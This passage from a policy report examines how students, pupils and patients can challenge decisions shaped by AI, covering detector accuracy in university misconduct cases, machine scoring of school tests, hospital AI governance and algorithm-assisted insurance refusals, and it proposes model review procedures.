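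The judgment comes from a trial-level court and rests largely on Adelphi's own rules, so a university that promises its students less might be harder to challenge. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, reports that a student in Houston who received an F over alleged AI use won an appeal within the university, rather than in court.

### What the student ombudsman expects

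In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's own procedures can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. In July 2025 it published guidance on AI misconduct, OIA's *Casework note*, with six case summaries. Its main rules are:

- The university has to prove misconduct on the balance of probability, meaning that it is more likely than not. The student does not have to disprove it.
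- The university must tell the student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so. It must share all the relevant evidence, including the detector's report, early enough for the student to respond.
- An oral examination (a viva) should test whether the student understands the work, and examiners should usually allow for the time that has passed since the student finished it. Students should also get to explain how they prepared the work, and it helps to ask them for notes and drafts.
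- Staff should consider whether they suspect a student because of a writing style that comes from a disability or from writing in a second language. Either may also have affected the student's understanding of what help was allowed.

If the university compares the essay with the student's earlier work, it should identify the earlier pieces. It should also explain what it thinks any file metadata it examines, such as editing dates, shows, so that the student can comment on both.

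In the first of the summaries, OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a university broke several of these rules. A student with autism submitted planning notes for an essay that a detector had flagged. The panel did not properly consider the notes, compared the essay with other work without sharing all of that evidence with the student, and gave a mark of zero. The ombudsman upheld the complaint, and the university reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. The student said that the detector had also flagged an earlier essay and that the university had accepted it as the student's own.

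Two complaints to the OIA involved problems with vivas. One university sent an international student no evidence before the viva, asked about the subject but not about how the student had worked, and then relied on the viva alone. It also dismissed the student's appeal without seriously considering their belief that the rules allowed Grammarly. The OIA upheld the complaint. Another university recorded that a student had admitted to using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned looking up synonyms on Google. The OIA upheld this part of the complaint and criticised the university for not asking for drafts or considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. But it agreed with the university that the student had received too much help from another person.

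Invented references are usually better evidence than a detector score, because anyone can check whether the sources exist, but they don't settle a case. One postgraduate blamed them on muddled notes and supplied the correct sources and earlier drafts. The university did not explain why this did not persuade it, and it offered to reconsider after the OIA raised concerns.

The ombudsman (OIA) rejected two complaints. In the first, a student had told examiners that AI had helped write a dissertation but had not declared this on the submission form, and complained that the university gave no credit for honesty. The OIA found that the university had clear rules, had considered the student's notes and replies, and had chosen a proportionate penalty. In the second, an MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector and alleged that AI had written part of it. The OIA accepted that the university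 could give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked than to the detector's result. A student's account of how they worked deserves the same treatment when drafts support it.

The ombudsman published these cases as lessons, so they don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

### How accurate are AI detectors?

The best-known evidence against AI-writing detectors is now mostly out of date. In 2023, Stanford researchers tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. The detectors misclassified over 61% of these essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes with native writers, as Aformeziem recounts in *Catching the wrong students*. The best detectors now do far better.

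Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran detectors on essays submitted to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022, before applicants could have used ChatGPT, so any flag was a false alarm. The detector GPTZero, on its strictest setting, wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of essays, depending on the year. Because each applicant wrote about five essays, between 0.5% and 1.4% of applicants had at least one flagged. They found no higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But the applicants were applying to a competitive graduate programme, so this result may not hold for students whose English is weaker.

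When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that GPTZero labelled "mixed", at any level of confidence, the share of applicants flagged was much higher, between 4.7% and 6.8%. Whoever chooses which label triggers an investigation therefore affects how many innocent students face one.

Smaller tests had similar results but are weaker evidence. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and another detector, Pangram, made no errors on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200 human texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 1,000 news articles and found that they disagreed on 118. Pangram classified 108 of these as AI-written, while GPTZero classified them as human.

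The strongest current case against detectors concerns students who write their own work and then have AI polish it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After an AI system revised the wording of the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%. The researchers then put AI-written versions through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI text, and both detectors missed more than 96%. A student who polishes their own essay with AI may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it.

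These were published abstracts, not student essays. The AI had instructions to improve the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar and which some colleges would forbid. Even so, a detector can at best find traces of AI in the wording. It cannot show who came up with the ideas or whether the rules allowed the help.

None of these studies tested Turnitin, the product used in Newby's case and in at least three of the ombudsman's cases. A college can't assume that the error rate of one company's software applies to another's.

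Some universities, including Waterloo in Canada and Curtin in Australia, have stopped using detectors, according to Aformeziem, who wants British universities to stop treating detector scores as their main evidence. But staff can still suspect students of using AI without a detector. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, the officers would have ranked the one classed as AI-written as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPTZero had classed as human about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written.

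The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. In 2023 and 2024, applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to get in than comparable applicants who did not. The programme had banned AI but never screened essays for it or accused anyone, so a wrongly suspected applicant had no accusation to contest. A student is in the same position when a teacher quietly takes off marks for "sounding like ChatGPT". A college should require staff either to report a suspicion or to mark the work on its merits.

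### How many flagged students are innocent?

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many students, because honest students usually outnumber those who cheat. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, and the detector flags 90% of those. If it also flags 1% of the 9,000 honest essays, it flags 900 AI-written essays and 90 honest ones, so about 9% of the flagged students are innocent. With a false positive rate of 4%, about 29% of them are innocent.

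In general, if *p* is the share of essays that are AI-written, *d* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* its false positive rate, the innocent share of flagged students is:

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

| AI-written essays among 10,000 | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Innocent share of flagged students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
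| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 900 | 360 | 29% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |

The last row shows why a college can't use a provider's error rate alone to decide how much to trust a flag. The detector is no worse than in the second row, but fewer students cheated, so a larger share of its flags are wrong.

These figures also show a problem with deciding cases on the balance of probability. Even in the third row, 71% of flagged students did use AI. A panel could therefore decide that each flagged student was more likely guilty than not and punish them all on the detector's evidence alone, including 360 honest students. To avoid this, the panel needs evidence specific to each student.

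Drafts can provide it. Suppose 80% of honest students and 10% of those who used AI can produce convincing drafts. Of the 1,260 students flagged in the third row, 378 would produce them, and 288 of those (76%) would be innocent. Of the 882 who couldn't, 72 (8%) would be innocent. Convincing drafts should therefore usually clear a student, but no student should be found guilty just for lacking them.

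False flags also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays at random, an honest student who submits 30 has about a one in four chance of at least one false flag. If the errors depend on writing style, fewer students will get false flags, but those who do will get them repeatedly. This may have happened to the autistic student whose essays a detector flagged twice.

### Machine marking in Texas

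Texas has used software to mark written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR, since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires the software, which learns from answers marked by people, to agree with human markers as often as human markers agree with each other. The software marks every English-language answer first. People then mark at least 25% of these answers, including unusual ones and those where the software has low confidence, often because they fall between two marks. If a person marks an answer, that mark stands. People mark all the Spanish-language tests.

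These checks work like a second review of only the least certain cases, so they can miss answers that the machine scored wrongly but with high confidence. For most answers, the remaining safeguard is to ask for a person to rescore them. The district pays $50 if the score does not improve, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. A rescore can't lower the result.

Many requests for rescoring succeed. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests that year and 35% came back with higher scores. At one high school, seven students moved from failing to passing their English test, which spared some of them a remedial class. Statewide, scores changed on about 28% of roughly 21,600 rescored tests.

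None of these figures is the software's error rate. Districts request rescores for tests whose scores look too low, which inflates the success rate. The 6,200 or so changed scores were only 0.2% of more than 3 million reading tests, but that share may understate the errors because nobody requested a rescore for most of the rest. If two careful markers often differ by a point in either direction, some rescored tests will go up by chance, and the one-way rule hides those that would have gone down.

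A Texas court accepted a similar argument when it ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote in July 2025 that rescoring can show whether the software and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. His point is fair for a difference of one mark but less convincing for third-grade tests, where 85% of the roughly 450 that Dallas submitted for rescoring went up, nearly 40% of them by at least four points out of ten. To settle the question, people would have to re-mark a random sample from each grade without seeing the first score, and count the changes in both directions.

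The fee affects who gets a correction. If Dallas paid for every test that did not improve, it spent about $176,000, or $93 for each score that rose. The high school's principal told The Dallas Morning News that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would be unlikely to risk $50. The district took that risk instead, so their children's tests got a second reading.

Texas has since removed this obstacle for some students. Since December 2025, it has automatically rescored the essay in a reading test when the student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency (2026)). A state law, House Bill 8, requires such rescoring by hand from the 2027–28 school year, but the agency chose to start early, as it explains in *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The second reading goes to the students for whom one mark matters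 most, and nobody has to notice an error, request a rescore or pay. But if a student is three points short because the software took off four, someone still has to request a rescore.

In 2026, a separate Texas review of very short typed answers raised the official ratings of nine schools and five districts, but the scoring engine had not marked any of those answers, according to The Texas Tribune.

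### The Massachusetts error and England's 2020 grades

In Massachusetts, a technical fault in 2025 caused AI software to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the education department said this affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

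Fewer than 0.2% of the essays were affected, so an overall accuracy figure would barely have changed. According to Boston.com, a teacher in Lowell noticed the problem when reading students' essays alongside their preliminary scores, and one essay went from zero to six out of seven. The state's contractor then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches. The teacher's check worked because the state lets districts query preliminary results before they become final, and because someone who knew the students could see both the essay and the score, which isn't possible when a school receives only scores.

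The algorithm used to set exam grades in England in 2020 was unfair to individual students even when it worked as intended. After exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict grades and rank their students. The algorithm then adjusted most A-level grades to fit each school's past results, so an excellent student could lose a grade because earlier students at the same school had done poorly. Checking the calculation again would not have helped. Within days of publishing the results, the authorities abandoned the algorithm and let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher.

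### A model procedure for a misconduct flag

The college in the earlier examples could handle a detector's flag as follows. The deadlines are suggestions.

1. Before the detector goes into use, the system owner, here the vice-principal, writes down what AI help each assignment allows, with examples such as grammar checkers and translation. The technical monitor runs the detector on at least 300 of the college's essays from before ChatGPT, including work by disabled students and second-language writers. Even no false flags among 300 would only suggest a rate below about 1%, so a larger sample is better. The system owner then chooses the strictest setting.
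2. The class teacher, as first reviewer, marks the essay before seeing the detector's result. If there is a flag, the teacher looks for other evidence, such as invented references. If there is none, the teacher closes the case and the student's record stays clean.
3. If there is other evidence, the integrity officer writes to the student within a week. The letter names the rule and the suspicious passages, and encloses the detector's report and any earlier essays that the teacher used for comparison. It asks for notes and drafts, offers an adviser and any adjustments for disability or language, and gives the student ten working days to reply. The mark stays pending in the meantime.
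4. The second reviewer, who teaches the same subject but not this student, reads the essay and the student's evidence before seeing the first teacher's opinion. This reviewer then meets the student, with the adviser present, and asks about both the content and how the student worked. A student who can't manage a meeting may answer in writing. The student receives the notes of the meeting and can correct them.
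5. Both reviewers separately write down whether misconduct is more likely than not, and why the student's evidence does or doesn't persuade them. The finding stands only if they agree. The integrity officer then sets the penalty and explains why a lighter one would not be enough. For a first, minor breach, a lesson on permitted AI use will normally do.
6. A teacher from a neighbouring college, who has had no part in the case, decides any appeal within ten working days. This person gets the full file and can change the finding, the penalty or both. The penalty waits until then.
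7. If the student is cleared, the integrity officer deletes the accusation from the record and releases the mark the same day.
8. Each term, the technical monitor reports flags, closed cases, findings and successful appeals to the oversight committee, broken down by subject, first language and disability. The system owner suspends the detector if one group receives far more false flags than others.

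A small college could let the vice-principal also act as integrity officer, but the appeal should still go outside.

This takes a lot of staff time. With 10,000 essays and a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 990. If the teacher's first look takes 15 minutes and half the cases take another three hours each, the college needs about 1,730 hours, or one person's full working year. A college that can't spare that time should run the detector on fewer essays or have students write more of their assessed work in class. It should still keep every step for the students it accuses.

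## Patients: clinical tools and insurance refusals

Patients seldom learn that software helped a doctor decide that a scan was normal, so hospitals have to catch most errors themselves. Insurers can wait for complaints because they notify patients of refusals by letter, and they may be tempted to rely on appeals instead of a first check.

### England's clinical safety officer

England has one safety standard for manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy and use it, DCB0160 (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). Under DCB0160, a hospital has to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The officer oversees a log of hazards, or ways the software could harm a patient, and a written case for why the hospital can use it safely. NHS guidance also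 calls for evidence of staff's safety competence and training. The duties cover deployment, maintenance and decommissioning (NHS England, *Clinical Risk Management*, 2018).

The referral tool's log would need an entry for the practice that writes two-line letters. The entry would describe the hazard (the letter leaves out the crucial symptom), the harm (an urgent patient waits for months), the control (someone phones the practice) and how the hospital would know the control was working.

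The safety officer would fit well on the hospital's AI committee because they are a clinician who neither bought the tool nor runs it. But approving the tool could also put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they are blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. To avoid that, the hospital should let the officer delay a launch and should record whenever managers go ahead against their advice.

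The standard has less legal force than many hospitals probably assume. They must "have regard to" it, which lets them depart from it after properly considering it. Parliament has strengthened the underlying law, so health bodies will have to comply with future standards, and IT suppliers can face the same duty. But the current version dates from 2018 and keeps the weaker wording. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Participants said that the standards had gaps, including on AI governance, and that the existing checks on compliance were insufficient. A consultation on revising both standards closed in September 2026. For now, a hospital may have a safety officer and a full hazard log that nobody outside the hospital has examined.

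### The Joint Commission's guidance

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Under the guidance, a hospital should name at least one person with technical expertise to lead its use of AI, and should keep its governing board informed of results and harm. It can use an existing committee for oversight. Before buying a tool, it should ask how the supplier tested it and whether the supplier will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. Once tools are in use, the hospital should check them more often if they drive clinical decisions than if they help with paperwork.

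The guidance also asks hospitals to report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent body. A body that receives reports from 200 hospitals could recognise a pattern in failures that a single hospital might see once in three years and put down to bad luck.

The guidance says hospitals should tell patients "when appropriate" that AI directly affects their care, and obtain consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that these qualifications leave the hard questions unanswered, such as whether every radiologist's report needs a disclaimer. None of the guidance's seven headings covers how patients can challenge a result.

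Palmieri and colleagues also worry about cost. Nearly two thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many can't afford to audit a product for bias. Among hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested its accuracy on their own data and only 44% had tested it for bias. Palmieri and colleagues ask why thousands of hospitals should each repeat work that one competent body could do for all of them, much as state agencies license doctors. This is a good argument for testing a product's general accuracy centrally, but hospitals would still need some local checks because a central laboratory wouldn't discover the two-line letters. These checks can be quite small.

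The guidance is voluntary but may still matter in court. Judges can treat it as evidence of what a reasonable hospital would do, and a doctor facing a claim could use it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. This puts a small hospital that can't follow the guidance in a difficult position.

CHAI (2025) announced that more practical playbooks and a certificate would follow, and both appeared in 2026. The certificate covers how a hospital governs AI but does not validate any product (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). A hospital could therefore hold the certificate and still have a tool that misses one urgent patient in ten.

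### What hospital committees turn down

*S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) describes the AI committee at UC Davis Health in California, which is made up of clinicians, statisticians, IT staff and specialists in equity and compliance. The committee first asks whether a proposal has a defined purpose, a way to measure results and the support of the staff who would use it. If so, it asks whether the developers trained the model on patients similar enough to the hospital's own, whether the predicted risks match actual outcomes, and whether the model works equally well for vulnerable groups.

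Between March 2021 and the time of the report, the committee evaluated 20 models. It approved 14, some on the condition that a pilot succeeded, and sent 11 to data scientists and statisticians for closer study. It stopped evaluating one because the departments involved did not agree on it, and withdrew another because of doubts about whether the information it used was fair. Williams and colleagues do not give the outcome for every remaining model.

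At the University of Wisconsin's health system, a central committee sets up a subcommittee for each tool, and the subcommittee keeps monitoring the tool after launch. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, report ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that performed too poorly to launch. One of the retired tools predicted busy days in an emergency department so managers could call in another doctor. The tool worked, but the department became so busy that it raised its daily staffing, and the prediction no longer changed anything. Without regular reviews, staff might have gone on maintaining the tool for years.

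Liao and colleagues admit that their committee may not know about AI that a supplier builds into a larger product without advertising it as an algorithm. A hospital can reduce this problem by asking every software supplier, at each renewal and major update, whether the product now ranks or scores patients or summarises their records.

CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that can refuse proposed uses of AI. The committee had rejected 17 by July 2026, according to *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the American Hospital Association's report on its leadership meeting. CommonSpirit, which had 260 AI tools in use, also dropped a supplier of note-taking software that could not meet its terms on patient data.

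These rejections show that the committees have some power, but not that they make good decisions, because none of the three accounts compares patient outcomes with and without the committee. Some errors appear only in daily use. AHA describes a tool at Intermountain, another health system, that misread a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A committee could approve a thousand good summaries without seeing that error, so the nurse who sees it needs an easy way to report it.

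A small hospital may do better with fewer AI tools. Mahaska Health in Iowa, which has one hospital, gave up its separate AI pilots in 2025, partly because its records supplier was likely to offer the same functions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

### What a patient can do about a clinical judgment

Patients may have fewer rights over a diagnosis than over a refused loan. Article 22 of the GDPR seldom covers a diagnosis because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Even where the article applies, patients have a right to give their view, but nobody has to act on it, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*. Asking for a human to step in is also different from asking for a different result.

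A patient can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. But *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it less clear whether someone in the UK could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue sample, because the law has traditionally left diagnostic methods to professionals. The right to refuse also doesn't help patients who think they need more treatment.

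In practice, a patient's best option is to ask the clinician what the tool produced, what information it used, and whether anything important was missing. Patients who are still worried can ask for a second opinion. They have no legal right to one in the English health service, but doctors seldom refuse. Complaints and negligence claims generally come too late to prevent the harm.

Some patients want more than this. In focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI, see the reasons for its recommendations and correct mistakes. Focus groups can't show how common these wishes are, but the wish to correct mistakes is easy to grant, because patients often know when a fact about them is wrong.

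### Ploug and Holm's case for a right to contest

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who work on medical ethics, have made the fullest case for such rights. In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), they argue that a patient can contest an AI diagnosis effectively only if they can find out four things. For a patient in the hospital's routine queue, the answers might be:

- What data did the system use? Only the family doctor's letter.
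- What biases might it have? It does badly on very short letters.
- How well does it perform? It misses one in ten urgent referrals.
- Which parts of the work did people do? A specialist read the letter for two minutes after seeing the label.

The hospital could give all these answers without knowing how the model works inside. Ploug and Holm therefore consider contestability less demanding than some proposed standards of explainability, and argue that it need not make the system less accurate.

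One objection is that these requirements hold AI to a higher standard than doctors, who don't disclose their error rates. Ploug and Holm reply that the requirements create no unjustified double standard. This is persuasive for data and the division of work, since patients can already ask a doctor what information they used and who else was involved. It is less persuasive for performance, because hardly any hospital could tell a patient how often a particular specialist is wrong. Still, it would be odd for a hospital to withhold an AI's error rate because it has no similar figure for its staff.

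Most of these answers would be the same for all 17,300 patients labelled routine, so each patient should also receive the reasons for the decision in their own case.

In *The Right to a Second Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion, which another, independent AI system could sometimes provide. They prefer individual rights to regulation based only on risk, which may leave patients with no right to invoke if an approved system misjudges them.

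Human second opinions would take up a lot of specialists' time. If 5% of the routine patients asked for one and each opinion took 45 minutes, specialists would spend about 650 hours a year on them, more than they spend on the first review. An AI second opinion would take almost none of their time, but the second tool may well miss the same patients as the first, and those patients would then hear that two systems gave the same result.

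A sensible compromise is to let a second AI system speed up a favourable answer to an appeal, but never reject the appeal. If the second system labels the patient urgent, the hospital books a provisional early appointment. If it agrees with the first tool that the patient is not urgent, a specialist still considers the appeal.

### Martha's Rule

English hospitals already offer something close to an urgent second opinion through Martha's Rule, introduced from 2024, though it was not designed for AI. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her parents' concerns about her condition went unheeded. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Under the rule, staff ask patients at least daily how they are feeling. Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient, and patients and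 families can request the same review at any hour.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the NHS recorded 4,906 calls, nearly three quarters of them from families. They led to 241 interventions that staff judged potentially life-saving, or about one for every 20 calls. There was no comparison group, so some of those patients might have received the same treatment anyway. Even if half of them would have, hospitals answered about 40 calls for each patient who benefited in this way, which is a modest amount of work for that benefit.

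Several features of the call would suit a challenge to an AI-influenced decision. The caller can say "She's getting worse and nobody is listening" without knowing what went wrong or whether software was involved, and nobody has to prove an error before the review starts. The call goes to clinicians outside the team that made the judgment, who can examine the patient instead of rereading the file.

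The rule works for hospital inpatients because their families can see them getting worse and a team can reach them within minutes. For outpatients waiting at home in the referral queue, the nearest equivalent is a phone line to a nurse who is not on the reading rota and can book an early appointment. Neither arrangement helps with a slow illness without noticeable symptoms, such as a small tumour that software missed on a scan. Those patients depend on the hospital to have scans read a second time, as in breast screening.

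### Who may refuse to pay for care

Many American insurers require prior authorisation, which means they must approve certain treatments before they will pay for them. A refusal is formally a decision about payment, but a patient who can't afford the treatment goes without it.

Federal rules are strictest for Medicare Advantage plans. These are private plans that cover many people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for people who are 65 or over or have disabilities. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review the request. Medicare told insurers in 2024 that they may use algorithms to help make decisions, but must base each decision on the individual patient. For example, an insurer can't stop paying for a nursing home just because software predicted that the patient would be ready to leave.

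This restriction is needed even if the software is very good. Suppose it correctly predicts that half of all patients with a certain kind of broken hip need no more than 17 days of nursing care, and the other half need longer. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 will stop too early for half of these patients.

Several states have passed their own laws on AI in these decisions.

| State | In force from | Main rule |
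|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make such a refusal, wholly or partly |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI may not refuse, delay or change care |
| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually and use independent judgment |

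An insurer could try to satisfy Nebraska's rule by having a doctor confirm the software's recommendation, because the software would then not be the "sole" basis for a refusal. Texas's wording, "wholly or partly", leaves less room for this. Arizona's rule comes closest to requiring meaningful human involvement because it regulates what the doctor does, but it is hard to enforce unless inspectors can see what the doctor read and how long the review took.

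State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, so they leave out a large share of insured Americans. Congress was considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF.

### Does the doctor really review the refusal?

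Clinicians may barely review the claims they refuse, although insurers usually answer criticism of their software by saying that a clinician makes every refusal. In the best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna objected that the process simply matched diagnoses to tests and did not use AI. It also said that nobody lost treatment, because the refusals concerned payment for low-cost services patients had already received. That makes the refusals less dangerous, but patients could still be billed, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to read a claim. Even so, a doctor had signed each refusal, as many of the new laws require.

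A regulator could test whether such reviews are real by asking insurers for records of how long reviewers spent on each refusal, which documents they opened, and what share of the software's proposed refusals they changed to approvals. A good tool should lead to few changes, so a low share doesn't prove that the reviews are inadequate. But a reviewer who opens no medical notes hasn't reviewed the patient's case, regardless of how many refusals are changed.

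Insurers can let software approve simple requests on its own, so that clinicians have time to properly review those that might be refused. A wrong approval costs the insurer money but rarely harms the patient, who gets care that their doctor recommended.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services that the administration considers prone to fraud or misuse.

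Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who has a spinal injection for back pain every few months. In February he drove two and a half hours to the clinic and learned that he now needed approval. He went back about a month later for the injection, bringing his driving time to ten hours. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt. Doctors and patients described the first months of the Medicare trial with words such as "horrendous".

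Federal officials argue that prior authorisation can reduce fraud, contain costs and protect patients from unsafe or unnecessary procedures. They also say that licensed clinicians, not software, decide whether a request fails to meet Medicare's rules. Critics object that the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. Officials respond that payments also depend on the quality of the reviews. Both sides could be right, because the clinician who makes the final decision still works for a company with a financial interest in refusals.

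Early complaints can't show how often WISeR wrongly refuses care, but they do show harm from delays, which appeal statistics leave out. Curry waited a month in pain for his injection, but because he eventually got it, nobody would count his case as an error. When a company rejects a request before treatment, the doctor can resubmit it as often as they like, but a formal appeal is possible only after the patient has had the treatment and Medicare has refused the claim. A patient who can't risk having to pay the bill may therefore never be able to appeal.

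### The nH Predict lawsuit

The main court case about AI and insurance refusals concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors and stop paying for nursing care, although it knew the estimates were often wrong. UnitedHealth says the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

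In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. The contract claim depends on what UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents, which told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions and did not mention AI. The case may therefore test whether a person's signature on a refusal is enough to keep such a promise.

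The complaint alleges that the software's error rate is above 90%, because patients win more than 90% of their appeals. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, appeals reverse about 18 of every 10,000 refusals, and the figures don't show whether the other 9,982 were right.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Better data are available on Medicare Advantage plans, which handled nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part, according to KFF's analysis of federal records. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals are rarer in the plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. In 2023 the insurers selling these plans refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks.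 Patients appealed fewer than 1% of the refusals and won 44% of the appeals.

Four in five appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals succeed, but the share of all refusals that are wrong may be lower. A doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal when the case is strong, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

Successful appeals make up 9.3% of all refusals (11.5% × 80.7%). Counting only these would be just as mistaken, because it treats every refusal that nobody appealed as correct. The next table uses a range of possible shares of wrong refusals among the 3.6 million that nobody appealed, assuming that every successful appeal corrected a wrong refusal.

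| Wrong refusals among those not appealed | Number | Error rate for all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9.3% |
| 5% | 181,000 | 13.7% |
| 25% | 907,000 | 31.4% |
| 80.7% | 2,928,000 | 80.7% |

Every row has the same appeal rate and the same overturn rate, so an insurer can't use those two figures to work out which row describes its own refusals. To find out, someone has to examine refusals that nobody challenged.

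The only federal check of refusals on a useful scale is a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general. Doctors and coverage experts examined a random sample of the prior authorisation refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same rate held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals that year were wrong, and at least 150,000 of those were not successfully appealed. The true number could be much higher, because some successful appeals overturned refusals that were correct when made because a document was missing. The sample is also seven years old, and insurers' software has changed a great deal since then.

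### A model procedure for a refusal

An insurer could handle requests for care as follows. The deadlines are suggestions, and a shorter legal deadline takes priority.

1. The software may approve a request but may not refuse one. Anything it can't approve goes to a first reviewer, a clinician in the relevant field whose pay doesn't depend on refusals or speed. This person reads the medical notes and records a view before seeing the software's recommendation.
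2. If a document is missing, the reviewer phones the treating doctor before deciding. This prevents refusals that an appeal would overturn a month later on the strength of a single scan.
3. The insurer sends the refusal to both the patient and the treating doctor. The letter names the reviewer, the deciding facts, the software's part in the decision and the facts that would change it. For a patient with a broken hip, it might read:

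> We have decided to stop paying for your nursing home after 9 May. Software estimated that you would need 17 days, based on other patients with a broken hip. Dr Shah, a rehabilitation specialist, read in your notes that you can climb stairs and that your daughter is at home, and agreed for those reasons. If either of these is wrong, you or your doctor can ring us. We will keep paying until a different specialist has answered you. You will not have to pay that money back if the answer is no.

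4. Either the patient or the doctor can appeal by phone, without a form. The insurer answers within 24 hours if waiting could cause harm, and within seven days otherwise. If it misses the deadline, it approves the care.
5. The appeal decider is another clinician in the same field, who does not work for the first reviewer's manager. They hear from the patient or the treating doctor before reading the first reviewer's reasons, and can approve the care themselves.
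6. If the appeal decider also refuses, the insurer sends the file to an outside reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. Medicare Advantage plans already have to do this, so a patient who is too ill to fight on still gets an independent decision.
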